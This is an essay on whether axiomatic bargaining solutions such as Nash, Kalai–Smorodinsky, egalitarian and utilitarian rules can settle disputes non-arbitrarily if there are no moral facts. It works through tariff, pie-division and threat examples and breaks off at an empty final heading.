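# Whether axiomatic bargaining escapes arbitrariness if there are no moral facts

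## Bargaining, preferences and the denial of moral facts

Axiomatic bargaining is a branch of game theory that studies how parties might divide the gains from an agreement. A theorist lists conditions that any acceptable way of settling disputes must meet, then tries to prove that exactly one rule meets them all. The method began with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It uses only information about what the parties prefer and what happens to them if they fail to agree. Neither looks like a moral fact, so the method has an obvious appeal for people who think there are no moral facts but still have to settle disputes and would rather not do so arbitrarily.

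### What moral error theory leaves standing

Moral error theory is the view that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that there are no such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist with an atheist, who thinks that "God loves you" is a failed attempt to describe the world. Likewise, the error theorist thinks that someone who says "stealing is wrong" ascribes to stealing a property that nothing has. Noncognitivists think instead that someone who condemns stealing is expressing disapproval and not stating anything true or false. Non-objectivists think that there are moral facts but that these depend on us, roughly as the price of a diamond does.

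In *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, Jaquet (2023) defends one version of the argument that nothing has the property. It rests on a claim about reasons for action. If you ought not to set a cat on fire, then you have a reason not to, and that reason can't depend on an institution, as your reason not to talk with your mouth full depends on etiquette. Nor can it depend on what you want, as a smoker's reason to quit depends on not wanting cancer. Jaquet denies that anyone has reasons independent of both. On an account borrowed from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you have a reason to do something (conventions aside) if and only if a fully informed version of you, deliberating without mistakes, would advise it. The advice depends on your desires, so two people who want different enough things would get opposite advice.

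If this is right, an arbitrator who calls a settlement fair has not yet given anyone a reason to sign it. Unless a party happens to care about fairness, or belongs to an institution that demands it, the arbitrator has to point to what the party already prefers.

Some philosophers think even this goes too far, because whatever undermines moral judgements also undermines judgements about a person's own good. Guy Fletcher uses this "parity" objection against error theory itself, since it seems undeniable that some lives go better than others for the people living them. Jaquet replies that the objection conflates two error theories. The first rejects normative facts that do not reduce to natural facts, and may well threaten prudence. The second rejects only reasons that depend on neither desire nor convention, so it spares prudential reasons, which depend on desire. The bargaining approach seems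 to need this reply or a similar one. Without it, an arbitrator would still know what the parties prefer, but could not say that their preferences gave them any reason to settle.

### A dispute over a tariff

Preferences settle some things by themselves. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the country will charge on the Union's goods during its accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. Suppose that the tariff t can range from 0 to 1, that accession at tariff t gives the Union a utility of 1 − t and the candidate a utility of t, and that both get 0 if the talks fail.

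Suppose someone proposes a coin toss in which heads means accession at a tariff of one half and tails means the talks collapse. Each side's expected utility is one quarter. Certain accession at the same tariff gives each side one half, so both have reason to drop the toss. The toss is not Pareto-optimal, because an outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. An arbitrator can explain this defect to either party without any moral premise.

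Every tariff from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, because any change helps one side at the other's expense. Pareto optimality rules out waste, so it can't settle a dispute over which of these tariffs to choose.

Nash discards nearly everything about such a quarrel and represents it as a bargaining problem, which consists of a feasible set and a baseline. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the parties can reach by agreement, and the baseline is the pair that they get if there is no agreement. (With more than two parties, the pairs become longer lists. In the technical literature, the baseline is called the disagreement point and written d.) In the tariff case, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Any one party can bring about the baseline by walking out, but reaching any other point requires everyone's consent.

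Theorists usually assume that some agreement is better than the baseline for everybody, and that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. We can interpret convexity as the assumption that the parties can agree on lotteries. For example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each of them values the toss at the average of the two outings.

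That averaging requires von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's preferences among gambles. In Nash's example, a Mr Smith may get a Buick or a Cadillac. Suppose Smith prefers the Cadillac, and assign 1 to the Cadillac and 0 to no car. If Smith is indifferent between a Buick for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the Cadillac, the Buick gets 0.7. Such numbers exist as long as Smith's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as ranking any two prospects and being transitive. The utility of a gamble is then the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

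The 0 and the 1 were free choices, however. If a function u represents Smith's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. So if an outcome has a utility of 0.7 for Smith and 0.5 for Jones, we can't infer which of them gains more from it. Any claim that one party gains more than, less than or as much as another is an interpersonal comparison, and preferences among gambles provide no basis for one.

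### Conditions first, then a proof

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. An axiom here is a condition on such rules, not a self-evident truth. For Kıbrıs, it is a property that a rule may have or lack, and a property that is desirable in one application may not be in another. Using the axiomatic method means choosing the properties before the rule. Ideally the conditions are weak enough for people to accept, yet together strong enough to eliminate every rule but one.

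Nash's theorem is the standard example. It uses four axioms, here in their modern form:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a party's utility does not change the outcome chosen.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions within the model receive equal utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: deleting options that the rule did not choose leaves its choice unchanged.

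The proof starts with any two-party problem, with both zeros set at the baseline, and the point where the product of the two utilities is largest. By scale invariance, the theorist may choose units that make this point (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with (1, 1) by lottery, and a mixture that gave the new point a small enough probability would have a product above 1, exceeding the maximum. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set that has the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its edge. In that larger problem the two parties are in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality force the choice of (1, 1). Returning to the original feasible set removes only unchosen options, so by independence the choice stays at (1, 1). When the change of units is reversed, (1, 1) becomes the point with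 the largest product in the original problem, so the rule must pick that point.

In the tariff case that point is a tariff of one half. The result has force because nobody assumed anything about products in deriving it. *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) describes axioms as a rhetorical device, meaning a tool of reasoning that can convince people. Someone who balks at the advice to maximise a function may accept a few simple conditions, and a theorem can then show that the advice follows from them. This works only on people who accept the conditions.

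### Predicting a bargain and arbitrating one

Theorists use such results in two ways. Used predictively, a bargaining solution describes what rational bargainers will do and is judged by how well it fits real negotiations. Used normatively, it guides an arbitrator choosing for the parties. Nash's article moves between the two uses within a single paragraph. The solution should consist of "rational expectations of gain", and a few lines later it represents what the bargainers might accept as "fair bargains".

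The difference shows when an axiom has to be defended. Nash defends symmetry by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled, which is a claim about the bargainers that may be false. A forecaster who finds that one of them is more skilled can drop symmetry and use a weighted version of Nash's rule that favours that bargainer. An arbitrator isn't forecasting a contest of skill, so they need some other reason for giving equal utility to parties in equal positions.

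An error theorist can accept the predictive use of axiomatic bargaining, since a forecast of where two hagglers would end up is an ordinary factual claim. But the forecast alone doesn't settle what an arbitrator should choose. The parties might want to skip the haggling and go straight to the predicted result. Their reason for accepting it would then be their wish to save trouble, which a party who hopes to beat the forecast may not share.

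### Three complaints in one word

People who object to a settlement often call it arbitrary, and they can mean quite different things by that.

A choice is *groundless* if the arbitrator has no reason for it. For example, a tariff of 0.37 is groundless if the arbitrator picked it only because some number was needed. This need not be a serious problem. Both parties may have good reason to toss a coin to decide between two tariffs if the talks would otherwise fail, even though there is no reason for the coin to land heads.

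A choice is *one-sided* if the arbitrator has a reason for it that some party lacks. Jaquet points out that it would be odd not to care what a rational version of yourself advises, but there is nothing odd about not caring what an impartial observer advises. An arbitrator who defends a tariff by appeal to an impartial observer therefore has a reason for it, but a candidate country that doesn't care what such an observer thinks has none.

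A choice is *artefactual* if it depends on a feature of the description that nobody can defend. Kıbrıs has a variant of the tariff case in which the Union's utility is 2(1 − t) instead of 1 − t. Its preferences among gambles are exactly what they were. Consider an arbitrator who adds up the two utilities and picks the largest total. Under the original numbers the total is 1 at every tariff, so the arbitrator is indifferent. Under the new ones it is 2 − t, and the arbitrator sets the tariff at 0. The Union wins everything because someone wrote down its preferences in different units. (Nash's rule gives one half either way. In a barter example of his own, Nash tells readers to regard the utility functions as "arbitrary".)

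An axiom can resolve one complaint without resolving another. Scale invariance stops the choice of units from mattering, but a party that believes it really stands to gain more than the other side might want a rule that takes this into account, and might ask what reason it has to accept scale invariance. One-sidedness is probably the hardest of the three complaints for an error theorist, who can't tell the reluctant party that it is overlooking a moral fact.

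### Neutral procedure or ideal of fairness

On the neutral-procedure view, a bargaining solution settles conflicts without favouring any conception of fairness. The best case for this view is that people disagree about fairness, so an arbitrator who begins with somebody's conception is already one-sided. Bargaining theory begins instead with what each party wants and what each gets without a deal. Its axioms assume little. Nobody benefits from waste, and nobody can defend one choice of units over another. If the numbers don't distinguish the parties, a rule that treats them differently must rely on something outside the problem. Nash defends independence by appeal to consent, arguing that two people who would settle on a certain bargain should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the options they would not take. If all these axioms are accepted, the arbitrator has no discretion,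 because the theorem shows that only one solution satisfies them.

The philosopher David Gauthier had much the same hope when he tried in the 1980s to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* states that in any such project, if the parties need prior moral norms to agree, it is unclear what the agreement contributes.

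Some engineers now take the Nash solution as given. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, want AI agents to propose settlements in areas such as supply contracts and legal disputes. They cite the four axioms and adopt the Nash solution as a "precise normative benchmark". Their system steers a generative model's proposals towards the Nash point. They measure "Nash efficiency", the product of the parties' gains as a share of the largest possible product. On a collection of human negotiations over camping supplies, steering raised the figure from 5.6 to 54.2 per cent. This use of the Nash solution is purely normative, since they treat the human bargainers' distance from the Nash point as a bias to correct rather than as evidence against the theory. They do not weigh rival solutions, and their score could not be used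 to compare them, since a system that reached another solution exactly would be scored as inefficient wherever the two differed, so the case for aiming at the Nash point rests entirely on the axioms.

On the fairness-ideal view, each bargaining solution embodies a particular and contestable conception of fairness. People who hold this view can fully accept Nash's theorem. They point out that if independence is replaced with a suitable monotonicity axiom (a condition that a party must not lose when the available options improve in a specified way), an equally valid proof shows that a different rule is the only one that satisfies the axioms. Logic doesn't determine which list of axioms to adopt, so anyone who chooses between them must rely on something else, and the natural candidate is an idea of what a fair division looks like. Gauthier, who also wanted to start without moral premises, arrived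 at a rule other than Nash's.

The choice of bargaining rule can matter a great deal. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) treat groups of people as bargainers over a single statistical model that makes predictions about all of them. In their data from North Dakota, the possible improvement from using age to predict income was about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimising the largest absolute shortfall from each group's best model gave the non-white group 82 per cent of its possible improvement and left the white group worse off than with no model at all. Equalising the fraction of possible improvement gave both groups 57 per cent. A defender of neutrality can reject the first result because a party that falls below its baseline would walk out, but this doesn't help to choose between rules that leave everyone above the baseline.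 Han, Banerjee and Sun prefer equal fractions, but they write that the competing criteria "embody different fairness principles" and that no criterion is best in every setting. They advise deciding first which axioms matter. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a 2026 survey, similarly finds that the behaviour of methods for training AI on conflicting preferences, including Nash bargaining, depends strongly on the welfare function that the designer picks.

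Even Nash's own solution can be derived using a moral principle. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti replaces Nash's independence axiom with the Suppes–Sen principle, a criterion of distributive justice. It ranks one outcome above another if the first would be better for someone and worse for nobody, once the parties are allowed to swap places. For example, utilities of (3, 5) rank above (4, 2) because swapping the parties gives (5, 3), which is better for both. Mariotti also proves that some of Nash's axioms already imply this ranking, so anyone who accepts those axioms is committed to it, whether or not they had justice in mind. A defender of neutrality can answer that a rule may agree with a principle of justice without resting on it. That seems correct, but Mariotti's proof still makes the axioms look less morally neutral.

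Every rule that Kıbrıs surveys depends on welfarism, the assumption that only the utilities of outcomes matter to the choice, and not the goods, needs or claims behind them. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same baseline therefore count as the same problem, even if one concerns tariffs and the other medicine. Defenders of neutrality see leaving out needs and claims as the way the method avoids taking sides, but those who hold the fairness-ideal view think that leaving them out already takes a side.

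People who see bargaining as a neutral procedure and people who think each solution expresses an ideal of fairness can agree on all the mathematics. They disagree about a party who understands an axiom and its consequences but rejects it. On the first view, the party must be mistaken by its own standards, either about its interests or about what the numbers mean, while on the second it may not be mistaken.

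## One dispute under five bargaining solutions

The tariff dispute looks the same from either side, so every rule that meets Pareto optimality and symmetry gives a tariff of one half. To see how bargaining solutions differ, we need a dispute that isn't symmetric. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a pie. Ann's utility is her share, x, and Ben's is √(1 − x), the square root of his. Both get zero utility if they fail to agree.

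Ben's square-root utility means that he dislikes risk. A guaranteed quarter of the pie and a coin toss for the whole pie each give him a utility of one half, so he would accept the quarter in place of the toss. Ann would accept no less than a guaranteed half. They are otherwise alike in the model, since both want more pie and either could in principle get all of it.

### Five ways to divide the pie

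Write u₁ and u₂ for Ann's and Ben's utilities, and d₁ and d₂ for their baselines, which are both zero here.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), which here is x√(1 − x). This peaks where its square, x²(1 − x), peaks. Setting the derivative 2x − 3x² to zero gives x = 2/3, so Ann gets 0.667 of the pie. She gets more than half because, at an equal split, moving one per cent of the pie from Ben to Ann raises her utility by about 2 per cent and lowers his by only about 1 per cent. The product therefore rises, and further transfers keep raising it until the two percentages match at x = 2/3.

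The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the ideal point (a₁, a₂), which consists of the best utility each party could get while the other does no worse than its baseline. The rule gives both parties the same fraction of their ideal gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

Ann and Ben would each get a utility of 1 from the whole pie, so the condition becomes x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0. Ann's share is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

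The egalitarian solution makes the gains themselves equal, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, and as large as possible. This gives the same equation, and therefore 0.618 again.

The utilitarian solution maximises the sum u₁ + u₂, which is x + √(1 − x) when Ann's share is x. The derivative, 1 − 1/(2√(1 − x)), is zero when Ben's utility, √(1 − x), is one half, so Ann gets 0.75 of the pie and Ben gets 0.25.

Relative utilitarianism also maximises a sum, but first puts each party's utility on a scale from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the ideal. As Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, writes it, the rule maximises

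(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

Ann's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so Ann gets 0.75 here too.

Ben gets less than half the pie under all five rules. This fits a general pattern that Kıbrıs reports for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, in which a party does better as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Ben therefore has a reason to hide his dislike of risk. If he could convince the arbitrator that his utility was 1 − x, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would give him half.

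### Why two pairs coincide

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the egalitarian rule applied after normalization, which fixes the zero and unit of each party's utility. Relative utilitarianism is the utilitarian rule applied after the same normalization. Normalization changes nothing in this example because both parties' utilities already run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the ideal. In general, each rule selects the same outcome as its normalized version whenever the two parties' ideal gains are equal. They would select different outcomes if Ben's utility were written as 2√(1 − x), even though this represents the same preferences.

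The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give Ann and Ben 0.618 each, but they rest on different assumptions about utility. An arbitrator who uses the egalitarian rule treats the two figures as equal amounts of something. One who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule need only hold that each person gets about 62 per cent of what they could have had. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this split as running through the whole theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume that utilities are meaningless numbers, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions assume that they have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

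### The axioms behind each rule

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky 1975) keeps three of Nash's four axioms and replaces the fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that if new options appear but one party's best possible payoff stays the same, the other party does not end up worse off.

Applied to Ann and Ben, their proof starts with a smaller problem whose corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.618, 0.618). This problem is symmetrical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality force the choice of (0.618, 0.618). The real problem contains all of these options and more, and both ideals are still 1. By individual monotonicity, neither Ann nor Ben can get less than 0.618 in it. No feasible outcome gives one of them more without giving the other less, so the rule must choose (0.618, 0.618) again. If the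 utilities had not already run from 0 to 1, scale invariance would have let the theorist rescale them first.

The egalitarian rule comes from a stronger condition, strong monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows in any way. Kalai proved in 1977 that only the egalitarian rule meets this condition together with symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality, and translation invariance (moving the zero of a party's utility scale makes no difference, though changing its unit may). The weak form of Pareto optimality rules out an outcome only if some alternative is better for everyone. If Ann could gain at most 1, while Ben could gain 2 without reducing her gain, the egalitarian rule would stop at (1, 1) and waste Ben's extra unit. This can't happen with the pie, since any part Ann doesn't get can go to Ben.

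For the utilitarian rule, Pivato cites a 1981 result by Roger Myerson about timing. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two problems Ann and Ben face. They could agree today on a plan that covers both, or wait and apply their rule to whichever problem comes up. The utilitarian rule gives them the same expected utilities either way, because the largest expected sum is the average of the two largest sums. A weighted sum would pass this test too, so the equal weights have to come from symmetry.

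Pivato's own theorem about relative utilitarianism instead puts conditions on an arbitrator who ranks whole rules. The arbitrator prefers one rule to another if the first is never worse for anyone and sometimes better for someone. The ranking must also stay consistent when the arbitrator mixes rules by lottery, even if the odds depend on the problem. Finally, the arbitrator is indifferent between always giving Ann everything and always giving Ben everything. This makes Ann's whole range of utility count as much as Ben's, and the lottery condition extends this to fractions of the range. An arbitrator who can compare any two rules and meets these conditions will rank no rule above relative utilitarianism.

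The table covers two-party problems, and for the two rules that maximise a sum it leaves aside cases where several outcomes tie.

| Solution | Ann's share | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
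| Egalitarian | 0.618 | weak form | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | 0.75 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The bottom row follows from the two uniqueness theorems. Relative utilitarianism satisfies the three axioms that Nash's theorem shares with Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Only the Nash rule satisfies those three and independence, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies those three and individual monotonicity, so relative utilitarianism fails both independence and individual monotonicity. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails strong monotonicity because new options can raise Ann's ideal. Her current utility is then a smaller fraction of that ideal, and the rule may lower Ben's utility to make their fractions equal again.

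Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, analyses the same division of a pie and concludes that picking a solution is "choosing an axiom, not an optimiser". That seems right, because no amount of computing would tell Ann and Ben which quantity to maximise. But Garrido-Merchán misidentifies the axiom at stake, claiming that scale invariance makes the Nash rule insensitive to risk aversion and that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks this property. Both rules are scale invariant, and they differ over independence and monotonicity. Scale invariance makes the outcome independent of the zero and unit of Ben's utility but not of its curvature, which moves the Nash outcome from one half to two thirds.

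### Whether the rules express ideals of fairness

Each of these rules is easy to link to an ideal. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give a game with two Pareto-optimal outcomes, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) to the players. The first has the larger total, the second gives the worse-off player more, and a fair coin toss between them, worth (3, 1.5) on average, has the largest product of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues write that each of the three "has a normative principle to motivate it".

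But an outcome can match an ideal even if the ideal played no part in anyone's reasons for choosing that outcome. We can test for this by asking whether the rule's outcomes also match the ideal in other problems, and whether someone who didn't care about the ideal could still arrive at the rule.

If the numbers measure benefit, the utilitarian rule does the most good in total and the egalitarian rule benefits everyone equally. But Ben's square root describes his choices among gambles. His enjoyment may be proportional to his share, as Ann's might be, and he may just hate uncertainty. If they enjoy pie equally, equal benefit means half each, and the egalitarian rule gives Ben less than that. Every division then produces the same total enjoyment, so the utilitarian rule doesn't increase it. Arbitrators who want the rules to express these ideals therefore have to add a premise about what the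 numbers mean.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs no such premise. Moulin (1988), in *Axiomatic bargaining*, describes the ideal behind it as relative egalitarianism, which gives each person the same fraction of the satisfaction they would get from having everything. The formula matches this ideal in every two-party problem. But someone could adopt the rule without accepting the ideal, because equal fractions appear in none of its axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky present the axioms as describing how players behave. It is also not obvious why fairness should depend on what Ann would get from the whole pie when nobody proposes giving it to her.

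Relative egalitarianism can even conflict with a very modest principle of justice. Mariotti gives a problem in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks utilities of about (0.779, 0.692), although (0.725, 0.8) is available. Swapping the parties' utilities in the second outcome gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both than the rule's choice, so the Suppes–Sen principle ranks the second outcome higher. A defender of the rule might object that swapping compares utilities between people, which the rule was meant to avoid. Mariotti replies that an arbitrator who doesn't know the right scale may still want a rule that never violates the principle, whatever the right scale is. Mariotti proves that the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that guarantees this, so relative utilitarianism doesn't guarantee it either.

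The Nash rule is the hardest to match with an ideal, because few people have moral intuitions about products of utilities. One suggestion is that it is a compromise between utilitarianism and egalitarianism. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution*, recalls Lloyd Shapley's 1969 proof that the Nash outcome is both utilitarian and egalitarian in the right units. If Ann's utility is multiplied by 1.5 and Ben's by √3, giving Ann two thirds of the pie makes both utilities equal to 1 and maximizes their sum. In the original units, Ann's 0.667 lies between the egalitarian 0.618 and the utilitarian 0.75, as it must in any two-party division of this kind.

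With three people, the Nash rule may no longer be a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Suppose that three people's utilities are 10, 6 and 1 times their shares of a pie. The utilitarian rule gives the first person everything, so the second gets 0. The egalitarian rule gives each person a utility of about 0.79. The Nash rule gives each a third of the pie, so the second person's utility is 2, well above what either of the other rules gives. A 2019 paper, *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*, reaches a similar limit with an axiom about trade-offs. When the feasible set grows, the axiom lets either total utility or the worst-off party's utility fall only if the other rises. Together with standard axioms, this singles out the Nash rule for two parties, but no rule satisfies them all for three or more.

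Even for two parties, theorists disagree about whether the Nash rule is closer to egalitarianism or utilitarianism. Horace Brock argued in 1979 that it is egalitarian because it equalises the parties' ratios of marginal utility to utility, which are both 1.5 for Ann and Ben at two thirds. Rachmilevitch argued in 2015 and 2016 that it is closer to utilitarianism. The 2023 paper tries to reconcile these views by defining a midpoint between the two ideals. For Ann and Ben the midpoint is at about 0.68, so the Nash outcome falls on the egalitarian side. But the definition combines utilities with marginal utilities, which depend on how one measures the pie. This verdict is artefactual in the earlier sense, because counting the pie as eight slices instead of one pie moves the midpoint to about 0.63 and puts the Nash outcome on the utilitarian side.

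The Nash rule can also be interpreted without reference to fairness. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, interpret it as maximising the probability that bargaining succeeds. Suppose, for example, that Ann accepts a proposal with a probability equal to her utility, and that Ben independently does the same. The chance that both accept is the product of their utilities, which is 38.5 per cent at the Nash division, 38.2 per cent at 0.618 and 37.5 per cent at 0.75. A mediator who only wanted a deal would choose the Nash division, though its advantage is tiny. People can therefore reach the same rule from a principle of justice, as Mariotti does, or from a wish to avoid failed talks, so adopting it doesn't commit them to any particular ideal.

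Arguments from rationality and self-interest support relative utilitarianism, even though it at first seems to be the clearest case of a rule that expresses an ideal. Pivato describes it as treating all parties' baselines as "morally equivalent", and likewise their ideal outcomes, and the arbitrator in the theorem ranks rules by moral intuition. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) instead derives the rule from standard axioms and two conditions of rationality, which require that randomising over actions make one neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off. Pivato's second theorem concerns people who care only about their own expected utility. They must choose one rule for an endless series of random future problems, and in each problem they have an equal chance of occupying each role. For a certain class of random problems, they prefer relative utilitarianism to every other scale-invariant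 rule.

That second argument could appeal to an error theorist, since it relies on self-interest rather than moral intuition. But Ben already knows which role he has in the dispute. Relative utilitarianism would give him a quarter of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 38 per cent. If this is the only pie they will ever divide, he needs a reason other than self-interest to choose as though he might have been Ann.

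## Choosing what each party gets without an agreement

The example so far assumes that Ann and Ben both get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose instead that Ann can take 0.3 of the pie without Ben's consent, while Ben still gets nothing without an agreement. The baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0), so the Nash solution now maximises (x − 0.3)√(1 − x). Setting the derivative of its square to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x − 0.3, and Ann's share rises from 0.667 to 0.767.

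The table gives Ann's share under this baseline and two others. In the first, Ben can hurt Ann as much as losing 0.3 of a pie would, without hurting himself, so the baseline is (−0.3, 0). In the second, Ben is guaranteed a fifth of the pie even without an agreement, while Ann would get nothing, so the baseline is (0, √0.2).

| Solution | Neither gets anything | Ann can take 0.3 | Ben can hurt Ann | Ben is sure of a fifth |
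|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.567 | 0.444 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.733 | 0.561 | 0.438 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.775 | 0.445 | 0.356 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.578 | 0.476 |
| Utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In this dispute, the choice of baseline affects Ann's share more than the choice among the four rules that use one. Changing the baseline while keeping the Nash rule moves her share by as much as 0.32, whereas switching among the four rules under any one of these baselines moves it by at most about 0.13.

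The utilitarian rule ignores the baseline, so it can leave a party worse off than they would be without an agreement. If Ann could take 0.8 of the pie alone, the rule would still assign her 0.75.

### What would happen anyway

In the tariff dispute, the baseline is the status quo, because the old tariff stays if the talks fail. An arbitrator can look up that tariff, and nobody has to think it is just. Each side also has its own reason to reject anything worse for it than the status quo, if the status quo would really continue. But suppose the Union would raise its own tariffs on the candidate country if the talks failed. The candidate could then insist on the current terms only by claiming to be entitled to them, and that claim would have to rest on a convention or a moral premise.

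The non-moral case for the status quo therefore becomes a case for non-cooperation, meaning whatever the parties would do if each looked after itself. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with two hot-dog vendors, here called Cara and Dan. Each chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Cara earns $3 per customer and Dan earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and earn $300 and $100. If Dan went to the airport instead, Cara would earn $600 and Dan $80, which is $280 more in total. Splitting this gain equally gives Cara $440 and Dan $240, so Cara pays Dan $160 to move.

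The non-cooperative outcome needs no moral premise either, but it isn't always well defined. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, imagines two roommates in the only available flat in town, negotiating over cleaning, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, and they will settle into some pattern of behaviour that neither wants to change alone. There may be many such patterns, and we can't tell from the description of the problem which one to expect.

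Vartiainen uses the axioms to determine the baseline too. Extended versions of Nash's four axioms single out a rule that picks a solution s and a reference point r together to maximise (s₁ − r₁)(s₂ − r₂). This removes the arbitrator's discretion over the baseline but moves it to the choice of axioms. Vartiainen notes that without the independence axiom, an extended Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with a different reference point also qualifies. The roommates might also have no reason to expect the reference point to result from a failure to agree, so a roommate who would do better in the expected quarrel than at the reference point could reasonably reject the settlement.

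### Threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cases where parties can threaten each other. As Kalai and Kalai explain it, each party first announces what it will do if there is no agreement. The two announcements set the baseline for the Nash solution. Knowing this, each party chooses the threat that leads to the best settlement for itself. Ben would threaten to hurt Ann even if he took no pleasure in it, because the threat cuts her share from 0.667 to 0.567.

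This baseline requires no moral premise, but Ben must be able to commit to his threat. Once the talks have failed, he gains nothing by hurting Ann, so she might doubt that he would do it. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting.

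When the parties can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai show that the main theories of bargaining with threats agree on a single outcome, which they call the CoCo value (for "cooperative-competitive"). To calculate it, they split the vendors' game into two games:

- In the cooperative game, each vendor receives half of their combined earnings. Both want the total to be as large as possible, so the value is half of $680, or $340 each.
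- In the competitive game, Cara receives half the difference between her earnings and Dan's, and Dan loses the same amount. If both play this game as well as they can, they both choose the beach, and Cara's half-difference is (300 − 100)/2 = $100.

Adding the two results gives Cara $440 and Dan $240. This matches the earlier split only because each vendor's best threat is what they would have done anyway.

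Suppose Dan learns how to start a rumour that would cost Cara $200 wherever she sells, and that starting it would neither cost nor benefit him. The half-difference at the beach falls from $100 to zero, so the CoCo value becomes $340 each. Dan gains $100 without starting the rumour. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that this holds generally. If you have an option that you don't care about but the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, it earns you $500. People who adopt the CoCo value therefore have an incentive to invent worse and worse ways of hurting each other.

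Kalai and Kalai prove that only the CoCo value satisfies a set of five axioms. Besides Pareto optimality, they require that a party who earns more than the other in every case gets the higher value, that a fixed bonus to one party raises its value by the same amount, and that adding a strategy which only mixes existing ones changes nothing. Diffractor blames the fifth axiom, monotonicity in strategies, which requires that a party never lose by gaining an option. If Dan were unable to stop the rumour, Cara might accept that she was in a weak position, as she would after bad weather. Monotonicity then requires that Dan do no worse if he gains the ability to keep quiet. But Cara has good reason to treat someone who chooses to hurt her differently from someone who can't help it.

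Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbitrator would naturally want to reward parties for revealing more options, since this helps maximise the total. That is a good reason to reward Dan for knowing about the airport, but it doesn't apply to the rumour, which can't increase the total.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* extends this kind of value to many players and makes the role of threats explicit. A group has an "effective threat" if it can guarantee that its members together earn more than everyone else together. One axiom requires that all players receive the same amount if no group has an effective threat. People who like equal division might accept that axiom without noticing that it allows unequal division whenever some group has an effective threat.

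### Making threats pay less

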